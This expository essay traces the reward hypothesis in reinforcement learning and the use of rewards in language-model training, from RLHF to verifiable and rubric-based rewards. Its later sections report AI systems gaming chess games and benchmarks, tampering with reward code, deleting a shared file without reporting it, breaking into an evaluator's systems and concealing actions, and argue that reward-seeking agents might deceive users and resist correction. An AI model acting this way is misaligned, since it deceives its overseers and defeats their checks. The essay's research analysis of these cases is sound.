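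Abel and colleagues used the mirror image of this example, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states. They found that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions does not help, because an agent can always reach the best policy by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever making the policy worse. If a reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, a path like this that starts at an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable ones. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state. The warehouse robot has no such chain, because to switch from left to right it must first change sides in only one aisle, which is unacceptable.

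A similar problem arises when a robot's task is to go all the way round a grid in either direction. Abel and colleagues explain that whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and this can't be determined from its position.

Sometimes a reward can separate good policies from bad ones only by also ranking the good ones, even if the designer did not ask for a ranking. Suppose the warehouse robot has to keep left in at least one aisle, and the designer gives +1 each time it keeps left. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the east aisle, the robot earns 10 for keeping left in both aisles, about 5.3 for the east aisle only, about 4.7 for the west aisle only, and 0 for neither. The three acceptable policies all earn more than the unacceptable one, but no reward can make them equally good without making the unacceptable one just as good.

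### Checking a goal by computer

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether a reward can express a given goal. A policy's return is the sum of all the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy receives it. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can either solve a set of such inequalities or show that it has no solution. If the goal is a set of acceptable policies, the software has to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

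The designer must know how the environment works to use this method. Abel and colleagues proved that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer must also be free to choose any numbers as rewards. If the rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding rewards that express a ranking of policies is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

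To see how common inexpressible goals are, the researchers chose sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each variation. In nearly every variation, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible goals are therefore not rare among arbitrary sets of policies. This is weak evidence about the goals people actually have, since those are unlikely to resemble random sets.

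Bowling and colleagues question whether a goal should be a set of policies. If the goal specifies what to do in every state, an agent needs little intelligence to achieve it. One of Abel and colleagues' examples depends on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. The alternative is to define a goal as a preference between possible outcomes, as utility theory does.

### Why one discount factor may not be enough

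Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a fixed discount factor can represent all reasonable preferences between possible futures. In Pitis's example, a walker follows a high, middle or low path along a cliff, and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100.

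A fixed discount factor gets these preferences wrong if the rewards give the walker's best plans their correct values. With γ = 0.9, staying on the high path forever has a value of −30 and staying on the middle path has a value of −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proved that the same thing happens with every γ below 1.

These figures result if, for example, the best plan is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path, and delaying that plan by staying on the same path for one step lowers the value by 10. Staying on the high path for one step is then worth 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. A walker who stays there forever receives −3 at every step, for a discounted total of −30. On the middle path, the reward is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the total is −20.

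A separate discount for each path solves the problem.

| Path | Correct value of staying forever | Value with γ = 0.9 | Reward that fits | Discount that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | −30 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0.875 |

With the figures for the high path, staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and delaying one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, as required.

Pitis derived this more flexible form from the four axioms of utility theory and three further axioms about acting over time. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans for later steps the same way before and after it takes the current action. The discount may depend on the state and the action. It may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future counts for little.

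A fixed discount can still lead to the right behaviour. Pitis proved that for any discount γ below 1, some reward gives the best policy its correct value and makes it the best choice, though the other policies may have the wrong values. This is a serious limitation, because an agent in a complicated environment may never find the best policy, and a reward that misranks the others could lead it from a better policy to a worse one.

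### A reward and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result in 2022 by adding only one axiom to the usual four. They called it memorylessness. If you prefer one future to another from a given state, you must still prefer it whatever happened before you got there. The utility of a step t followed by a future τ (tau) then has the form

u(t · τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Suppose two futures are worth 10 and 4. After a step with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, they are worth 6 and 3. The order stays the same, but the gap is half as large.

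A plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity: earlier events must affect neither which of two futures is better nor how much better it is. An even stronger axiom applies when only the result matters, as in chess or tennis but not in gymnastics. The utility is then the potential of the final state minus the potential of the starting state, like the undiscounted total of Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping rewards.

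### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues used these ideas to state exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They defined a goal as a preference between gambles on finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Their theorem is that such a preference satisfies the four utility axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, if and only if it has a utility function with

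u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here t is one observation and action, and t · h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step but must lie between 0 and 1. An empty history has a utility of 0.

The fifth axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories you will experience, and you must add an extra step, such as an hour in a waiting room, to the start of one of them. The axiom requires you not to care which one you delay, even if you greatly prefer one history. If the histories are worth 10 and 2 and the wait is worth −1, the average is (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 if you delay the better one and (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 if you delay the worse one.

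With a discount of 0.9 for the wait, the delay also reduces the value of what follows. On a fair coin toss, you would now rather delay the worse history, for an average of 5.4 instead of 5. To compensate, the axiom requires you to be indifferent when the delayed history, whichever one it is, has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Both choices then average about 5.16. In general, the axiom requires that an extra step at the start shrink the gap in value between any two histories by the same factor, γ(t).

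If one of the two histories is empty, this axiom gives the equation u(t · h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the reward u(t) is the utility of the single step t.

The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference between two futures but not to reverse it. The warehouse robot's goal violates this axiom. The designer prefers the robot to keep to the same side in both aisles, so the side it kept to in the east aisle determines which side she prefers in the west aisle.

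Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if, after some point in time, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. This lets the same theorem cover tasks that end, discounted rewards and average rewards. They have also published a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether a preference between histories is a good definition of a goal.

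### Incomparable values and strict priorities

Under these definitions, the reward hypothesis is false for any goal that breaks one of the five axioms. A designer who considers justice and mercy incomparable, for example, violates completeness. Under Aumann's version of utility theory, she can still use a utility function that agrees with every comparison she makes. But that function also ranks the pairs she considers incomparable, and an agent that maximises it will act on those rankings.

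Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose a designer wants as much safety as possible and considers speed only to break ties. Plan A scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, plan B scores 0 and 1, and plan C scores 0 on both. One policy follows A with probability 0.501 and C otherwise, so its average scores are 0.501 for safety and 0 for speed. A second policy follows A or B with equal probability and averages 0.5 on both. The designer prefers the first because it is slightly safer, but a weighted sum ranks it higher only if safety counts more than 500 times as much as speed. If the difference in safety were one in a million, the weight would have to exceed 500,000. The required weight keeps growing as the difference shrinks, so no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

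Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities among objectives, or rankings by the worst of several scores, except in special cases such as objectives that never conflict.

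Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including those that choose actions at random. This is a demanding test, and a designer who cares only about the best policy may just need to give safety a large enough weight. They reply that finding the best policy is usually not feasible in complicated tasks such as robotics, so the reward must also rank the policies an agent is likely to learn instead.

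### Risk and possibility

The designer who wanted the fastest plan with at most a 5% risk of the pit has a goal that violates independence, as shown earlier, and it can violate continuity too. Suppose the fast plan has a risk of exactly 5%, the slow plan has none, and a reckless plan has a risk of 8%. She prefers the fast plan to the slow one and the slow one to the reckless one. Mixing any chance of the reckless plan into the fast one raises the risk above 5%, which makes the mixture worse than the slow plan, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good to her as the slow plan.

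Other people dislike risk without setting a limit. They might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this attitude with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root of the total. The certain 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

A Markov reward generally cannot express a utility equal to the square root of a return. Ignoring discounting, the first reward of 1 would add 1 to the utility and the second would add only 0.41, so the reward would have to depend on what the agent had already received. Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. Both rewards therefore produce the same attitude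 to risk.

This result covers sequences that may be impossible in a particular environment. If every state can be reached in only one way, the state reveals the past, and a designer can produce the square root by adjusting the rewards. But she would have to know the environment in detail, and the same rewards might produce different behaviour elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent can follow this instruction without ever going back. A designer could turn it into a reward by listing all the states from which return is impossible and penalising the agent for entering them. But the list may be wrong if somebody then installs a one-way door. In each environment, some reward ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment.

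Such instructions can be useful when an agent trains in a simulation. If the simulation underestimates the danger, an agent that avoids every state from which an accident could quickly follow has a margin of safety that an agent avoiding only the accident may lack.

An agent may still learn from experience to achieve a goal that no single Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk aversion and some goals about possibility.

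### What a richer state can repair

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that some of these failures come from a poor description of the state. If the warehouse robot's state includes the side it last kept to, a reward of +1 for keeping to the same side expresses the goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for the version with two different actions. No Markov reward can express that ranking, but it can be expressed by a reward machine, a device with a few internal states that track relevant past events and determine which rewards apply.

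Extra memory also helps rewards express some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between actions that give rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. The agent can follow the second policy only if it remembers the first reward. Once the state includes that reward, the designer can reward the opposite choice.

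In the extreme case, where the state contains the whole history, a reward can express any goal that satisfies the four utility axioms. But if each step has four possible combinations of observation and action, there are more than a million ten-step histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate state will rarely see the same state twice, so it will learn very slowly. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory or computing power may be unable to calculate such a reward.

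Adding memory to the state cannot make a reward express a goal that violates any of the four utility axioms. A complete record of a trip does not contain the probability that the trip would end in the pit, so a reward based on that record cannot express a 5% limit on that probability. The record also does not determine how much mercy is worth a given amount of justice. For a goal about what is possible, the state would have to include facts about how the environment works, which someone would have to find.

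Another remedy is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can always pick out a chosen set of deterministic policies. In the warehouse, for example, the designer could measure how often the robot keeps left in each aisle, from 0 to 1, and subtract the west figure from the east one. If the discounted trips are suitably weighted, the difference is a return from a Markov reward. If she requires this return and its negative both to be at least zero, only the two consistent policies pass out of the four deterministic ones. A robot that tossed a coin on every trip would also pass, although it would not do what she wanted.

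### One goal language among several

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan called for a more careful view of the reward hypothesis. They asked researchers to recognise the conditions under which rewards can express a goal, not to abandon rewards. They did recommend abandoning the other two dogmas: focusing on environments more than agents, and treating learning as the search for a solution instead of continual adaptation.

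Lexicographic rewards are one alternative for goals that do not meet those conditions. Each reward is a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares policies by the first number and considers the second only if there is a tie. Hausner showed in 1953 that utilities can have several dimensions if one drops the continuity axiom, and Shakerinava and colleagues extended the idea to Markov decision processes in 2025.

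This lets a designer put safety before speed without choosing a weight. But the agent will then give up any amount of speed for the smallest gain in safety, which may be more than she intended. Ties are also hard to detect in practice, because methods such as value iteration often only approach the exact values. Two equally safe actions may therefore seem to differ slightly, and the agent would then never compare their speed.

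In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as one of many languages for writing goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. They therefore regard the numbers as the goal's syntax, or form, and the preferences between policies as its meaning. Potential-based shaping changes the form but preserves the best behaviour. The form can still affect how easy a goal is to plan for. "Cook at home more" may be easier than "eat out less", because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

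Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages by what they can express and whether they support dynamic programming. The following are six of them.

| Goal language | Supports dynamic programming? | Range compared with a Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Yes | Same |
| Reward with constraints | Yes | Greater |
| Lexicographic reward | No | Greater |
| Satisficing | Unknown | Greater |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Greater, including goals about the order of events |
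| Reward-producing programs | Varies | Greater, including goals about the order of events |

A formalism can express goals that a Markov reward cannot and still be unable to express some that a Markov reward can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* gives a ranking of policies that a Markov reward can produce but linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events, cannot.

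Languages also differ in how easily an agent can combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have settled on discounted Markov rewards partly because values are easy to compute from them. They also speculate that any goal related to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference. This claim is much weaker than the reward hypothesis, because a preference need not satisfy any of the five axioms.

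## Rewards in the training of language models, 2017–2026

Unlike AlphaZero, which started with random moves and learned chess from wins, draws and losses, a language model begins training with rewards after it has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of human text. After this first stage, called pretraining, the model can already write an essay or a program, but it may also answer a question with a list of similar questions, as some web pages do. Developers use rewards to make useful continuations more likely.

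Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer comparable to the rules that decide who has won a chess game, so developers either learn a reward from people's judgements or choose tasks where a program can check the result. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 2,000 papers and found a general shift from frequent, hand-written rewards for progress to rarer rewards, including those based on human preferences.

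### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method based on people's judgements of which of two attempts better matches a goal. Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts by a simulated robot looks more like a backflip, but a reward for a backflip is hard to write in terms of the robot's joints. People also struggle to demonstrate a backflip for a robot whose body is a different shape from theirs, so inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, is of little use.

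They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the totals would predict people's choices. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

This is the earlier formula for inconsistent choices, with σ = 1, applied to whole clips. Chess ratings predict results in a similar way. The training minimises a loss, which for each comparison is

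loss = −log P(the clip the person chose).

If the network gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.88. If she does, the loss is 0.13, and training pushes the two totals slightly further apart. If she chooses B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes them together about seven times as strongly. Because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the researchers also assumed that one choice in ten was random, which lowers the prediction to 0.84.

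Meanwhile, the agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and people judged new clips of its behaviour. Collecting judgements throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Agents learned most of the standard tasks from 30 minutes to five hours of human work, and the backflip from about an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On some tasks, agents did better with human judgements than with the task's own reward, perhaps because people also favoured partial progress.

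If two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the prediction of which one people will prefer. Comparing such clips can't determine the average reward, so Christiano and colleagues set it to zero. As in the corridor, this is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long a task lasts.

### From video clips to chatbots

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

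| Step | Data | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | About 13,000 prompts with answers written by people | A model that imitates good answers |
| Reward model | About 33,000 prompts with several answers ranked by people | A number for any prompt and answer |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts with no human labels | A model whose answers get higher numbers |

Ranking answers is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four answers gives six pairs.

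Contractors judging the results preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the fine-tuned one 85% of the time. The fine-tuned model also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required it to keep to a given text. Its performance fell on some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing more text prediction into the training.

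Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the reward reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. In a preliminary test, contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much as those who had. A single number is also a poor way to represent disagreement. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reward model fits these choices by giving A about 0.4 more than B. A model that only maximises reward will then always give A, so the 40% will never get the answer they prefer.

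### The penalty for drifting

A reward model has seen only a small sample of possible answers, so it may give a high number to a strange one. The usual remedy is to penalise the language model for moving away from the version that existed before reinforcement learning. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the arrangement. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one reward, and the episode ends. The total it maximises, on average, is

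r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's number. π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the earlier version gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, the program can calculate the penalty one word at a time.

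The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the only possible answers are a plain one, which the earlier version gave 90% of the time, and a flattering one, which it gave 10% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the flattering one 2.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of the flattering answer under the best policy |
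|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0 | 100% |

A strong penalty limits the damage when the reward model overrates flattery, but it also limits the improvement when the higher-scoring answer really is better. Training therefore balances the reward against staying close to human text and examples, rather than maximizing the reward alone. Those texts and examples already contain a great deal about what people want.

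### Rewards that a program can check

A program can often check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024, the company skipped the stage of training the model to imitate human answers, and the rewards depended only on whether the final result was right and the answer had the required format.

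DeepSeek's learning algorithm has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards, without using a critic. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The algorithm makes every word in an answer more or less likely according to that answer's score, much as Michie's matchbox machine treated every move in a game alike. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from their rewards.

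During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The model also began to write longer chains of reasoning and to check and revise its steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts this, but the model's pretraining text already contained many examples of people correcting their own work. The result shows that a simple reward can bring out such habits in a model pretrained on human text, but it does not show that the reward could have created them without that pretraining.

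The reward also left out things people care about. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. A later stage also used reward models trained on human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

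Formal proofs can be checked more strictly. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in full in 2025, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program that solved a fourth, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with the contestants was not exact, because people translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took days. Later systems have performed much better.

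Comparing final answers may reward a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Lean rejects any faulty proof, but it will accept a valid proof of a statement that was mistranslated into Lean.

### From a burning boat to a rubric

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average about 20% higher than human players. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails to do what the designer wanted.

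The same thing can happen less visibly in a language model. When no program can check an answer, developers often have another model grade it against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and add up the points. If a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one is to tell the patient to call an ambulance, an answer that misses only that one still scores 0.9. Vamplew and colleagues had objected to weighted sums on similar grounds.

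*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what such a reward does. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions for 300 steps, in three separate runs. They measured how many of the rubrics' points it earned and how well it met other criteria, written by doctors, that were not used in training.

| Model | Rubric points | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
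| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria that must all hold | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training, the model's answers were four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one against burying the advice to seek care.

The incentive was visible before training. In 300 of the untrained model's answers, naming one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not help, and a stronger penalty for drifting helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Keeping the wording of the criteria but requiring groups of them to be met together recovered a third of the loss. The full method, in the last row of the table,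 also cancels a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

This experiment is strong evidence that the form of the reward caused the damage, because the researchers changed that form while keeping the model and learning algorithm the same. But another language model, not doctors, judged whether the answers met the doctors' criteria. The damage also depended on the subject. For writing tasks, two judges strongly preferred the trained model to the original.

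### Cheating after training

Researchers also use "reward hacking" to describe cheating by models that have finished training and no longer receive rewards. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had models try to win at chess against Stockfish, which they could not beat fairly. According to Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026), OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36% of 123 runs.

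In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

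| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each model attempted each variant only five times, so small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

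These rates can't be traced to the rewards used in training, because Gray Swan tested finished models that differ in pretraining, rewards and any training against cheating, and nobody outside the companies can vary one of these at a time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating sometimes attempted it in cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable. AISI concluded that training techniques probably matter a great deal, but it did not isolate the effect of rewards.

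How often a model cheats also depends on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, while 94% cheated among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. The models' training was the same in all these conditions, so it does not explain the differences.

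### Whether a trained model wants reward

The boat agent's behaviour raised its reward, but this does not show that the agent had any idea of reward. Alex Turner made the same point about trained systems in general in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent need not come to want it. He reserved the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

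Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The thoughts that lead to each reward are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those thoughts. If the robot later discovers it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about buttons instead of rubbish.

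One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim only at that. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward, so it doesn't distinguish between the two aims.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has always received +1 for leaving, and somebody then installs a button in the first cell that gives +1 for every press. An agent that has only learned to step right will walk past the button, but one that predicts the reward from each possible action and chooses the highest will stay and press it. Ideal planners such as AIXI are of the second kind, and Turner accepts that they would take control of their own reward. In 2023 he added a note that the essay was about methods that adjust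 a policy directly, without a model of the world. Most training of language models uses such methods.

Some critics replied that Turner was attacking a view few researchers held. They said that the learning algorithm targets reward whatever the trained policy aims at, and that a designer can sensibly think about the two separately. Others argued that his claim covers only a narrow class of agents, and that reward hacking shows language models do pursue reward. Turner has since answered that hard-coding a test's expected results is an unintended way of satisfying the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake.

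Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise by itself. He had assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other aims. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, and about machines that seek them, before it receives its first reward, so rewards could strengthen such thoughts from the start.

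*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published by Anthropic in 2024, is the closest experimental test so far. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery, and then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Turner's supporters can point out that the tampering was rare, while his critics can point out that it appeared at all without direct training.

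Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. This incident is harder to classify. A benchmark score is not a training reward, and an agent might want a high score because it takes that to be its task. Its written reasoning may not reveal its motive either, since "I need a higher reward" can simply mean "I need to do well". Turner has said that it would count against his view if a model, after ordinary training and without instructions to do so, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

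*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes target states from measures of success. A measure of success, such as a reward, shapes an agent during training, and the agent acquires target states that it then acts to reach. If training stops before release, the agent still pursues its target states, but the measure no longer shapes it. On this account, a model that cheats is pursuing a target state, such as "all the tests pass", that was a good guide to reward during training. This explanation fits most of the cases above, and it implies that the two traditions in this history describe the same system at different stages.

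### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that progress from training on human text was slowing and that agents would soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from people's opinions of an answer. For example, if a user asked for help getting fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's later feedback would adjust how these were combined. They acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would carry new risks, but thought adjustable rewards could let people correct mistakes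 before they became serious.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this left the central problem unsolved. If the reward ultimately depends on a user's reported satisfaction, a capable agent may get more of it by deceiving or pressuring the user than by helping. It would also have a reason to prevent corrections that would lower its reward, and the plan to correct rewards gradually works only while the agent allows those corrections. His argument is strongest for agents that plan ahead using predictions of reward, the kind Silver and Sutton hoped to build.

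Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure how bad the result would be against two reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose these are 100 and 0. An agent that knocks over a vase might bring the value down to 99, which is harmful but not catastrophic. An agent whose badly written goal leads it to undo most of what people have built might bring it down to 5. The definition does not estimate how likely such an outcome is. It also represents people's preferences by a reward and a discount factor, so it depends on the assumptions questioned in earlier sections.

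### Sutton's objection to language models

On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an agent that keeps learning as it acts and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

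Four days later, he explained his objection at a conference in Shanghai. According to Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父* ("The Father of Reinforcement Learning"), he accepted that language models are useful and have created economic value. But he said that they are trained to behave like people, with no goal and no reward, so they have no way to judge whether their actions are good or their statements are true. He also said that they pass on human knowledge but cannot discover any of their own.

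This description fits pretraining, but not the models that companies release. DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded for correct answers, which is a goal in the sense Sutton has defended since 2004. When Lean checks a model's proofs, the model can get feedback that a proof is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Sutton cited AlphaProof in the same talk as evidence for learning from experience, although it too began as a language model.

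His own test of purpose also counts against him, because reward-trained models pass it. In the talk he quoted the psychologist William James, who held that the mark of a mind is reaching a fixed end by varied means. A setup mistake made one of AISI's cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model taking it tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Other models tried several methods within a single test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and concealed something.

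A defender of Sutton could reply that a model trained on human text may only be continuing the story of a determined hacker, as Leibo and colleagues' theory of pattern completion would suggest. But if the model keeps changing its methods until it reaches the same result, whether it is only continuing a story matters little to anyone who has to predict or stop it. The reply also fits poorly with the rubric experiment, in which changing only the reward changed what the model did.

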